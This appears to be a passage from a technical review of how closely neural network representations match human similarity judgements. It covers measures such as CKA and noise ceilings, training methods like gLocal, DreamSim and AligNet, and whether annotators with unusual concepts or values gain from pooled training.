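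In the square, any three answers include one that matches a second in detail and the third in caution. Annotator A groups it with the second and annotator B with the third, so they disagree on every triplet. The two pairs are equally close in the model's representation, and if the model breaks ties at random, it agrees with each annotator half the time. No single set of triplet judgments could have a higher average agreement with the two annotators.

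### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Two other measures start from the coordinates. Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per unit of the first system, with each column's average subtracted, and let Y be the same for the second system. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the similarity of every two items in each system. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, in its common linear form is

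CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale. It uses the similarities themselves rather than their ranks, so the dimensions along which items vary most dominate the result. In the square example, CKA is 0 between annotators A and B, 0.71 between the model and either annotator, and 1 between the model and the average of the annotators' similarity tables. Correlating distances puts these scores in the same order but gives different numbers, so a CKA of 0.7 and a matrix correlation of 0.7 do not indicate equal closeness. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, object that such scores give the degree of similarity without showing how or why two representations are similar. For example, the score of 0.71 between the model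 and A does not show that A disregards caution.

Procrustes distance lays one arrangement over the other. After scaling X and Y so that the squares of their entries sum to 1, the researcher finds

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q can be any rotation or reflection and the double bars denote the square root of the summed squared entries. If the two systems have different numbers of dimensions, columns of zeros make up the difference. The distance is 0 when the arrangements coincide and never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. A and B are at that maximum in the square, and the model is 0.77 from each. Procrustes distance ignores the same things as CKA, but once the arrangements lie on top of each other, a researcher can see which items are still out of place.

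### Matching items without labels

All these measures assume that the researcher knows which item in one system corresponds to which in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport drops that assumption and looks for the matching that best preserves distances. If D and D′ are the two dissimilarity matrices and Γᵢₖ is the share of weight that matches item i in the first system to item k in the second, the method minimises

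Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

The search can settle on a poor local solution. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* (2024) added a term that smooths the matching, ran the search with 500 smoothing strengths, and kept the result with the lowest objective value. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used the method to compare how people and large language models arrange colours.

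A small difference between matched matrices can be misleading on its own. In the square, swapping the detailed, bold answer with the brief, cautious one turns A's matrix into B's exactly, so the difference after matching is zero even though A and B disagree on every triplet. Their disagreement appears only in the matching, which pairs at most two of the four answers with themselves. Researchers therefore need to check how many items the method matches correctly, which requires labels that the method itself doesn't use.

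Comparisons between models suggest that a few labels can greatly improve matching. Dhimoila and colleagues trained systems to align the concepts of different networks, matching whole distributions with a simpler method than optimal transport. On real data, matching without labels failed to pair individual items meaningfully, but supplying the true pairs for 1 per cent of the data corrected this. The study did not match one person's concepts with another's.

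### Two kinds of noise ceiling

A model that scores 0.5 could be poor, or it could be as good as the data allow. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given the variability in the judgements. Nili and colleagues estimate it for a group as a range. They score a model by correlating its matrix with each person's separately and averaging the results. For the upper bound, they score the group's average matrix as if it were a model. This overestimates the ceiling because each person's own data are included in the average. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which underestimates the ceiling because that average comes from limited data.

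For the square, the ceiling has an upper bound of 0.5 and a lower bound of −0.5, and the model reaches the upper bound. Nili and colleagues advise a researcher whose best model reaches a ceiling far below 1 to improve the experiment and reduce the noise. But A and B answer without noise, so better measurement would not raise the ceiling. The usual statistics make it hard to separate measurement noise from real differences between people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, divide the variance of a model's score into a part due to the choice of people, a part due to the choice of items, and a remainder. That remainder combines measurement noise with the way particular people respond to particular items.

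A ceiling computed from one person's repeated answers leaves out differences between people. Hebart and colleagues estimated ceilings both within and between people for the THINGS photographs. The ceiling between people was about 68 per cent, close to the 65.5 per cent that Andrews and colleagues found for faces. When the same person saw a triplet again, their answers were consistent 86 per cent of the time. A model given the identity of the person answering could therefore, in principle, predict much of what looks like noise in the pooled judgements.

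The gap of 18 points is only a rough guide to how much such a model could gain. Hebart and colleagues treat 86 per cent as an upper bound because they repeated each triplet after only 16 to 20 others, so people may have remembered their answers. But agreement between repeats can also understate how predictable a person is. Someone who chooses one image nine times in ten and another the tenth time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, yet a model that always predicts her usual choice will be right 90 per cent of the time. Repeating the triplets on a later day would reduce the memory effect but not this understatement.

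### What brought vision models closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues used odd-one-out accuracy to find out what makes a network's representation more like a person's. They used 1.46 million judgements from 5,301 people to compare networks that differed in size, design, training data and training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve). The networks are now several years old, so the results are best treated as historical.

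Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, had a correlation of only 0.099 with agreement with people. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Agreement varied substantially with the training objective but little with the network's design. Among networks trained on unlabelled images, some learned only to represent views of the same image similarly, while others also learned to represent different images differently. The second group agreed with people more, although the first classified images better. Networks trained on captioned images, or on a very large and varied set of labelled images, agreed with people most overall.

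The researchers also fitted a linear probe to each network, a table of weights W that replaces every xᵢ with Wxᵢ. They fitted W to people's choices and tested it on held-out images. This raised accuracy considerably and narrowed the differences between networks. The best networks reached between 60 and 61.5 per cent accuracy, against a ceiling of 67 per cent. Networks trained on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images performed similarly, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap. The fitted W also improved agreement on two other sets of images, which people had arranged on a screen by similarity. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but royal and sports-related objects were much harder.

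Both the fitting and the ceiling pooled the 5,301 people. A network at 67 per cent would have matched the best single set of answers, but its accuracy for any particular person could be well above or below 67 per cent.

A researcher can prompt a language model for similarity ratings and build the matrix from its replies. Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, had OpenAI's models rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 common words on a scale from 0 to 100. They simulated different participants by giving the model a title and surname, such as Dr. Nguyen or Ms. Olson. GPT-4's average matrix correlated 0.70 with the human average, up from 0.46 for GPT-3.5. However, GPT-4's simulated participants resembled one another too closely, and no model reproduced both the typical agreement between people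 and its range. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. The 0.70 also compares one average with another, as did the correlation that reached 1.0 in the square example. Ratings given in text need not reflect the model's activations, and rating the similarity of single words is a very different task from judging whole answers.

### The problem of flexible fitting

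A linear probe raises scores but makes them harder to interpret. In the square, a probe fitted to A's answers would set the weight on caution to zero and match her exactly, and one fitted to B's answers would do the same for B with the weight on detail. A probe fitted to both annotators at once would leave the weights equal. The score without a probe measures how close the model's representation already is to a person's. With a probe, the score measures how much of the person's arrangement can be recovered from that representation using the probe's weights, of which there are a million for a network with 1,000 units.

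Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one, using artificial judgements whose source they knew. They fitted probes for 20 vision models to the THINGS judgements and adjusted each model's randomness to match people's. They then had one model generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 to these from scratch, and checked whether that model predicted them best. A random pick would be correct 5 per cent of the time. The procedure identified the right model in fewer than 20 per cent of cases with a few thousand triplets, fewer than half with 100,000, and just under 80 per cent with 4.2 million.

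The errors favoured particular models. A version of OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, repeatedly scored best on data that other models had generated. Giving every model a probe of the same size did not help. Models whose arrangement the probe had to change most were the hardest to identify, which suggests that fitting erases the differences a researcher wants to measure. On the human judgements, several fitted models came close to the ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

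The standard defence against overfitting is to test on new data. Schütt and colleagues recommend fitting a flexible model on some people and items and testing it on others, so that memorising either doesn't raise its score. But Avitan and Golan tested on images left out of the fitting, and the wrong model still often scored best.

Restricting the probe, or doing without one, makes models easier to tell apart but lowers their accuracy. Avitan and Golan cite work by Han and colleagues in which CKA, which involves no fitting, ranked the true model first whenever it was among the candidates. Those tests used noiseless network activations, and CKA did not separate families of models well when the true model was missing, as it always is with human data. Choosing items on which the candidate models disagree may be a more promising remedy, since most randomly chosen triplets do little to separate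 them.

How much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. A developer who only wants to predict an annotator's choices can use the best-fitting model even if it arrives at them differently than she does, as long as new items resemble those it was fitted to. Claiming that the model shares the annotator's concepts requires stronger evidence than a high fitted score.

### The influence of other items

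A more basic objection is that a person may have no fixed distance between two items. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 against treating similarity as distance, because people's judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric. Someone may find x more like y than y like x. In a triplet, the third item supplies context for comparing the other two. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* (2025), a study of word meaning in a form of dementia, gives the example of "cow" and "dolphin", which are an obvious pair when the third word is "music" but not when it is "calf".

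Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built context into the measure. In one of their examples, the three images are a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. A model with fixed positions groups the two vehicles and leaves the dog out. When a picture of a deer provides the context, people group the two images with animals and leave the canoe out. The researchers calculate the similarity of images i and j in context c as

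s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ,

where x̃ᵢ is a transformed and rescaled version of the network's activations and A_c is a table of weights that a small network produces from the context image. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 per cent over a model without context, and it helped with all six vision models they tried.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much context matters elsewhere. Participants chose the two images out of eight that were most like a central one, and the researchers counted each unchosen image as the odd one out. The central image was therefore part of the question. The result still supports Robert Nosofsky's 1986 reply to Tversky that distances can describe similarity if context can change the weight of each dimension. Changing the weights accounts for context but not for asymmetry, because s(i, j | c) is the same in both directions.

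The other reply is to average over contexts. Hebart and colleagues argue that a broad set of objects gives a similarity measure that doesn't depend on any particular third item. In the dementia study, nearly every pair of words likewise appeared in more than one triplet. An average over the contexts the experimenter chose is a reasonable target for a general map of objects, but it would be a poor guide to a task in which one context keeps recurring.

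Context also complicates the comparison of annotators. If A_c weights only detail in one context and only caution in another, A and B could be the same person on two occasions. When two people judge different triplets, a difference in context can look like a difference between the people. Preference comparisons may have the same problem, since annotators always judge an answer alongside its alternatives. None of these experiments used chatbot answers, so the size of the effect for such answers is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to show several annotators the same set of answers, and show one annotator the same pair among different alternatives. A dataset with one annotator's label per item allows neither comparison.

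## Who gains when a model is trained on pooled similarity judgements

A linear probe fitted to people's similarity choices shows how much of the structure in those choices a network already represents. Researchers can also use the probe's output as the network's new representation. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, did this in a simple form, learning one weight per feature of a vision network so that the reweighted features reproduced people's similarity ratings. Three later methods, gLocal, DreamSim and AligNet, extend this idea. Each pools its annotators' judgements, and most of the reported benefits are averages over tasks or people. Few of the experiments checked whether the results were worse for any annotators.

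### gLocal

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) uses people's odd-one-out judgements on triplets of THINGS photographs. The researchers first fitted an ordinary linear probe W, which they call the "naive" transform. It made the networks match human similarity judgements much more closely but perform worse on other tasks. The triplets are random, so most contain three unrelated things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. People's answers show that animals belong together but contain little information about how dog breeds differ. The naive objective has no term to preserve such fine distinctions, and the transform overwrote them.

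The gLocal transform minimises

(1 − α) × L_global + α × L_local + λ‖W − cI‖².

L_global is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the transformed network assigns to a person's choice. For L_local, the researchers turn each image's similarities to all other images into a probability distribution that gives close neighbours most of the weight. L_local penalises any change from the original network's distribution. The last term pulls W towards cI, where c is the average of W's diagonal entries. Multiplying by cI rescales every dimension equally, so it keeps the original arrangement. α sets the balance between matching people's choices and preserving neighbours.

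The table shows results for one version of CLIP. "Few-shot" means classifying images after seeing five labelled examples per class, and anomaly detection means spotting images that don't belong to a known class.

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy (%) | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour (%) | 100 | 12.2 | 76.3 |
| Few-shot accuracy, average (%) | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
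| Anomaly detection, average (out of 100) | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The gains were greatest on tasks where broad categories mattered. On a task with 13 broad categories and unfamiliar members of each, one network's accuracy rose from 65.3 to 71.9 per cent. Two versions of CLIP with different training images became about 0.5 to 1.1 points worse at telling apart 100 object classes and at recognising textures. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on the broad-category tasks but hardly at all on others. The human judgements in the data seem to matter. When the researchers fitted the transform to answers that deliberately differed from people's, it either changed nothing or made performance substantially worse.

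Pooled judgements change the broad layout, but the fine distinctions still come mostly from the network. An annotator who disagrees with the network about those distinctions would therefore gain little from this method, no matter how many other people contributed.

### DreamSim

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected finer judgements by showing people a reference image and two variations, and asking which variation was more like the reference. A text-to-image model generated the pictures, which differed in features such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of items. The researchers then fine-tuned existing networks with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

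*DreamSim* sought judgements that were, in the words of its abstract, "nearly automatic and shared by all observers", so its data can reveal little about annotators who think differently. That choice makes sense for a general measure of visual similarity, but it means that a good score on these images is weak evidence about cases where people disagree.

Training of this kind has helped models count objects, retrieve images of a particular object and divide an image into its parts. Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on the DreamSim data did better at all three tasks than counterparts without that training, according to a summary in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025).

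Predicting how people use their representations is harder. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) reports two learning tasks. In the first, 91 people delivered pictured gifts to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes. Each of the 120 trials showed a new picture, and people had to learn from feedback what each dinosaur liked, such as metallic things. In the second, another 82 people chose between two pictures to earn points, under similar hidden rules. The researchers gave simple linear learners the same sequence of pictures and feedback, using representations from 86 networks, and checked how well each learner predicted people's choices, including their mistakes.

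None of three methods for making networks more human-like improved these predictions consistently, and DreamSim made them worse. gLocal sometimes helped, and on average it raised the learners' own accuracy. But it had an advantage because Demircan and colleagues derived their hidden rules from THINGS odd-one-out judgements, the data gLocal was fitted to. Across the networks, success at predicting choices correlated 0.54 with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS and had no correlation with performance on DreamSim-style fine comparisons.

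The kind of similarity also matters for other benefits. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares vision models and finds that those closer to people's coarse judgements are easier for people to interpret, but finds no such pattern for fine visual similarity. So a model can move closer to its annotators' judgements without becoming more useful to them in other ways, and can even become less useful.

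### AligNet

Human judgements are expensive, so AligNet uses a model to simulate more of them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe the method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a preprint of work that *Nature* published in 2025. They first fitted a linear transform of a large vision model to the THINGS judgements. This "teacher" reached 61.7 per cent odd-one-out accuracy, against a ceiling of 66.7. They then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, used the clusters to choose triplets, and recorded the probability the teacher gave each possible answer. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the "students", to give probabilities close to the teacher's.

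Every training label comes from one teacher model of an average person. Disagreement among the original annotators can still appear as uncertainty in the teacher's probabilities, but the labels don't record which unusual answers came from the same annotator.

To test the student models, the researchers collected new human judgements on three kinds of triplet: images from very different categories, images from within one category, and images on either side of a category boundary. The students improved most on the first kind, the coarse triplets, where they matched the majority of people on 36 to 57 per cent before training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. Within categories, most students improved, though one that was already near the human ceiling stayed at about 63 per cent. The students' uncertainty also became a better predictor of how long people took to answer.

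The benefits extended to ordinary vision tasks. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All the networks also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

### Beating human agreement

In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, people agreed with one another only 62 per cent of the time on the coarse triplets, less often than the trained models agreed with the majority. Majority answers are easier to match than one person's answers, so this doesn't mean the models are more human-like than people.

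Suppose that on every triplet 60 per cent of people choose one image and 20 per cent choose each of the others. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100 per cent against the majority and agrees with the average person 60 per cent of the time. The model agrees with everyone about equally often if different people dissent on each triplet, but if the same people always dissent, it matches 60 per cent of people every time and the rest never.

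Annotator i gains mᵢ − bᵢ from such a model, where mᵢ is how often she agrees with the majority and bᵢ is how often she agreed with the model before training. If the original model did no better than guessing, bᵢ is one third, and she loses only if she agrees with the majority less than a third of the time. The weakest AligNet student started close to that level, at 36 per cent. An annotator who agrees with the majority half the time gains 17 percentage points over a guessing model, but loses 5 points if the original model already agreed with her on 55 per cent of triplets. The same pooled signal can therefore benefit every annotator when the starting model is poor and harm some of them when it is good.

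Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an AligNet model with a baseline model without human alignment. When the two models gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model. Cases where the models agree don't affect the comparison, so the AligNet model matched every participant's judgements better across the triplets tested. This is good evidence that a pooled signal can benefit everyone in a group, at least for judgements of images, but it doesn't show whether people with unusual judgements gained less.

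### When partial alignment is worst

The three methods assume that making a model's representation more like people's always helps. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that the relation between this similarity and few-shot learning is U-shaped, with models learning best from a few examples when their representations are either very similar to people's or very different.

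In their argument, Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Bob learns where it belongs by asking questions such as "Is it closer to the cat or the lorry?", and Alice answers from her own representation. Each answer carries one bit of information. If Bob's representation would give the opposite answer with probability ε, the exchange is like a telephone line that flips each bit with that probability. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line as

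C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The number of answers Bob needs grows as 1/C, where C is the capacity. The capacity is 1 when ε is 0, 0.53 when ε is 0.1, 0.19 when ε is 0.25, and zero when ε is 0.5, because the answers are then no better than coin tosses. It is 0.53 again when ε is 0.9, because Bob can reverse every answer Alice gives him.

But Bob must know that the answers come from Alice. Suppose half of his answers come from people with ε of 0.1 and half from people with ε of 0.9, and none are signed. Each answer then has a 0.5 probability of being flipped, so he learns nothing. If the answers were signed, each would carry 0.53 bits. Real annotators rarely disagree this much over similarity, but pooling can destroy information in this way even when each annotator supplied it quite reliably.

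To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned new image classes from 1 to 80 examples. The models most aligned with these judgements learned far better than the rest, and those with medium alignment did worse than those with low alignment, even after allowing for how well each model classified ImageNet. Highly aligned models also tended to be more robust to misleading photographs and to sketches and paintings of familiar objects.

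The low end of the U is harder to explain with the theorem, which predicts a benefit from misalignment only when ε is above 0.5, meaning the model disagrees with people more often than it agrees. In the statistical test, the bottom of the U was at the average model. A model can have low alignment compared with 490 others and still agree with people on most questions, and the theorem predicts no benefit for such a model. The evidence that high alignment helps is much firmer, although it comes from comparing existing models, which differ in many other ways.

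### One teacher and many learners

Differences between users also matter when the model teaches them. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) arranged items on a grid and sorted them into classes. The teacher sees every label and reveals one example per class. The student guesses the other labels, usually from the nearest example on her own grid, where some items are in different places. An example that is typical for the teacher may therefore mislead the student.

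In experiments with 480 people and machine teachers, high alignment could make up for many labelling errors. Students did about as well with a teacher who mislabelled 40 per cent of items but had an alignment of 0.8 as with a teacher who made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3. The researchers varied the teachers' errors after collecting the data. In some layouts, people ignored the nearest-example rule, which made the pattern less clear.

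They then simulated a class whose teacher knew every student's grid and chose the examples that maximised average accuracy. This worked very well with one student, but as the class grew, average accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off. Matching students to teachers by alignment and error rate beat random assignment, and for the best students in particular it beat sending everyone to the most accurate teacher. The simulated students always used the nearest example and never changed their grids, so the rate of decline may not carry over to people. The reason for the decline is more general. One set of examples has to suit everyone, and the more the students differ, the worse the best compromise becomes.

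### DreamSim reweighted for one person

A model fitted to one person avoids that compromise. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, an October 2026 study, made a personal version of DreamSim for each of eight people. Each person had spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together. DreamSim codes an image as 1,792 numbers. The researchers left DreamSim itself unchanged and fitted 1,792 weights per person, so that the similarity of images i and j for person k is

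Sₖ(i, j) = cos(wₖ ⊙ eᵢ, wₖ ⊙ eⱼ),

where eᵢ is the code of image i and ⊙ multiplies it, number by number, by the weights. A penalty keeps the weights close to 1, where the model is ordinary DreamSim. The cosine squares every weight, so this is a pure case of reweighting.

They fitted the weights on 80 images and tested them on pairs of the other 20, repeating this with different splits. Ordinary DreamSim's similarities had an average rank correlation of 0.245 with a person's own arrangement, compared with 0.314 for the personal version, which was better for all eight people.

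Some of that improvement may not reflect individual differences. Ordinary DreamSim was trained on choices between variations of an image, whereas the personal versions were also fitted to this arrangement task and this kind of photograph. A fairer comparison would use a single set of weights fitted to the other seven people's arrangements. Higashi made that kind of comparison for faces, and the personal model still did better. The weights here do capture some individual differences, because the personal models largely reproduced which participants had judged alike, with a correlation of 0.77.

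Chong and colleagues then used ordinary DreamSim and the personal version to retrain models that predict each participant's brain activity. The models' agreement with the participant's own similarity judgements rose from 0.19 to 0.29 with ordinary DreamSim and to 0.38 with the personal version. Both kinds of retraining made the predictions of brain activity less accurate, by 7 and 9 per cent.

The reported statistics also show how many people gained. The Wilcoxon test ranks the eight participants' changes by size and adds up the ranks of any that go against the trend. For training with ordinary DreamSim, that sum was 2, so one participant lost, by less than most of the others gained. A single loss that small could easily be noise. For training with the personal version, the sum was 0, so everyone gained.

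### Language models

All the results so far concern images, but some evidence suggests that training moves language models closer to the average person's concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more like a third, using a set of 128 objects from THINGS. They arranged the objects by similarity using each model's 35,000 answers, then compared this arrangement with one derived from people's pooled THINGS judgements. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a close match, even after they allowed for model size and other features.

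Developers of a few model families have published versions from successive stages of training. Across these versions, both supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation brought the model's arrangement closer to the human one. A later stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had less effect. Studdiford and colleagues stress that there were few such versions and that their evidence is correlational. Tuned models are also better at following the instruction to reply only with the item's name, which could explain some of the improvement. Newer and more capable models aren't necessarily closer to the human arrangement. Several open models with lower benchmark scores matched it better than GPT-5.4 did.

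That study's target is one arrangement for everybody, so a rising score doesn't show what happened to the variety of concepts. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) examined variety directly in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, using five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023 and 2024. One model in each pair had an extra stage of preference training. They simulated many people with each model by making its output more random or by putting different text before the question, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job.

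In one test, each of 150 simulated people twice named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. If everyone has the same vague idea of a word's colour, one person's two answers should differ about as much as two people's answers do, whereas if people have different ideas, each person will be more consistent than the group. The average gap between these two kinds of variation was 15.8 for real people, and no model came near it. The other test repeated Marti and colleagues' comparisons of animals and politicians, using the same clustering method, and estimated the probability that a simulated population held more than one version of a concept. For real people this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, and only a few models without the extra training reached those levels.

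Preference training slightly reduced variety on both measures, by about 0.5 on the colour score and 0.08 on the probability. Models based on Google's Gemma were partly an exception. Simulated people disagreed with one another, often at least as much as real people, but their disagreements rarely formed consistent groups. Adding randomness produced noise instead of different points of view.

This is limited evidence about human feedback, because four of the five pairs used preferences generated by AI. The fifth, Llama 2 and its chat version, used human preferences, but the untuned model gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it from both tests. Their study therefore has no matched before-and-after comparison for human feedback. The models are also small and old by current standards, and a model could lose the ability to simulate a varied population but still serve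 one user well.

The two studies are consistent with the idea that training pulls language models towards an average. Neither measured whether any individual found the model better by their own judgements after training.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports, among its main results, how much an annotator's gain depends on her distance from the group average. Geometry alone does not guarantee that unusual annotators gain least, because the gain also depends on where the model started. In one dimension, if the group's average is at 0 and the model starts at 2, pooled training moves the model to 0. The model's distance from an annotator at −3 shrinks from 5 to 3, while its distance from an equally unusual annotator at 3 grows from 1 to 3. An experiment therefore has to record both how far each annotator is from the average and where the model started relative to her.

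For the results to apply to language-model feedback, the items should be chatbot answers. Three hundred people might each judge 700 triplets over several days. Of each person's triplets, 100 would go into the training pool, 200 would be the same for everyone and measure how often that person disagrees with the majority of the others, and 400 would test the model before and after training. These batches must be separate, because a careless answer that counted towards both a person's distance from the majority and her gain from training would create a link between the two.

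Careless annotators can also be mistaken for people who think differently, since their judgements will look far from the average and they will gain little from any model. To control for this, researchers could retest annotators on a later day and compare unusual annotators with typical ones who are equally consistent.

The researchers would then train three kinds of model: one on the pooled judgements, one adjusted to each person, and one adjusted to a randomly chosen other person. The third would show how much of a personal model's advantage comes from extra training on the task in general. If only one of the old and new models matches a person on 28 per cent of the test triplets, the standard error of that person's gain is about 0.026, so a true loss of 0.05 would be barely detectable. A trend across 300 people would be much easier to detect than a change for one person.

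If gains were positive at every distance, the pooled signal would serve everyone, even if it served typical annotators better. If gains were negative for people whose judgements were consistent but unusual, the signal would serve the majority and harm a minority. The personal models would show how much more each person could have gained, which is the regret that Xu and colleagues propose to measure. Researchers could try a first version with existing data, because Andrews and colleagues recorded who made each of the face judgements they collected. The result would hold only for faces, but it would help researchers decide whether to pay for 700 judgements per person on chatbot answers.

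## Telling disagreement about concepts from disagreement about values

An annotator who makes consistent but unusual choices may group answers differently from her colleagues, or she may want different things than they do. Her choices often fit both explanations. Research on inferring goals from behaviour shows what can go wrong when an observer picks the wrong explanation, and a geometric model of preference shows how many answers it takes to distinguish the two.

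### The argument that concepts come first

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a machine can't reliably infer what people value without knowing which concepts they are using. Their argument has three premises:

- What a person does depends on how she represents the situation as well as on what she wants.
- People's representations often differ from the observer's, because attention is limited and people leave things out.
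- An observer who ignores this will mistake effects of her representation for evidence about her values.

They conclude that an observer must align its concepts with a person's in order to align with her values. In their example, someone who doesn't realise that part of the street is a bike lane may stand in it, and an observer who assumes she knows will infer that she wants to be hit by a bicycle. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe a young child and an adult who may both want fair shares of juice but disagree about which shares are fair. The child watches someone pour the same amount into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and still believes the tall glass holds more.

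The 2023 paper states the argument in terms of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person's path ζ through a task and infers the reward function R that she is pursuing:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

To calculate P(ζ | R), the standard method assumes that the person plans with the true rules of the task, T, which specify where each action leads. Rane and colleagues replace T with her construal T̃, the simplified version of the rules that she actually plans with, and infer both unknowns together:

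P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They also give a limit on how much reward an observer could lose on the true task by ignoring the construal:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃).

R_max is the largest reward, γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, and the mismatch runs from 0 to 2. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1, but it doesn't show that large losses happen. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a person who thinks an open door is locked has a mismatch of 2, which puts the limit at 180. Any two ways of acting in that task differ by at most 20, so the limit rules nothing out.

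### The grid-world experiment

The stronger evidence is a simulation by Rane and colleagues, based on the following example. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the simulation's grid version, the two goals are a pink and a yellow square, the buildings are dark blue blocks, and the unlocked passages are light blue "notches" in the blocks. The simulation had four people, one for each combination of preferring pink or yellow and understanding notches or not, and each walked through three grids.

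The difficult case is the person who prefers pink but ignores notches. She reaches pink in one grid and settles for yellow in the other two, where only a notch leads to pink. The standard method counts the visits and confidently but wrongly infers that she prefers yellow, while joint inference gets her preference right. In the other three cases, the two methods do about equally well.

Joint inference succeeds because in one of the three grids she could reach pink without using a notch. In the other two, a person who prefers yellow and a person who prefers pink but ignores notches would both go to yellow. From those two grids alone, a program that modelled the construal could not have determined her preference. That uncertainty is better than a confident mistake, but resolving it requires a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

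A hundred people watched the same paths and judged what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about notches. In the difficult case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the others. Their preference judgements correlated 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with the standard method, though each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to notches and would always pick their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are given it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

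### How far the premises hold

The simulation supports the first premise, but the difference it models comes from a missing fact. Alice would change her route as soon as she learned that the building was unlocked. Most of Rane and colleagues' practical examples also involve missing information. For instance, some people don't apply for financial support because they haven't heard of it. But an annotator who groups dosage figures with dangerous advice may know everything her colleagues know about an answer and still group it differently.

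The studies of animals, politicians and faces support the second premise well. But they found many kinds of difference, while the program in the grid world had to consider only two construals, both supplied in advance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in real settings.

The third premise holds only in some circumstances. Ignoring the construal caused a mistake only when the thing the person had overlooked blocked the option she preferred. Even the mistaken conclusion that she prefers yellow correctly predicts her behaviour in the two grids where she went to yellow, but it fails when circumstances change, for example when someone puts up a sign pointing to the notch. A reward model that fits an annotator's past choices with the wrong explanation can fail in the same way.

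Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that concepts must come first. The successful program inferred the construal and the reward together, from the same paths. Values can also influence concepts. Rane and colleagues build on a theory called value-guided construal, in which people simplify a problem in ways that help them solve it, so someone with no interest in the pink square has less reason to notice the way in. And people can sometimes agree on an outcome without sharing the concept. For example, if the adult pours the juice into two identical glasses, the child will accept the shares as fair. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that an observer has to consider both explanations whenever they would lead to different decisions.

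### The ideal-point model

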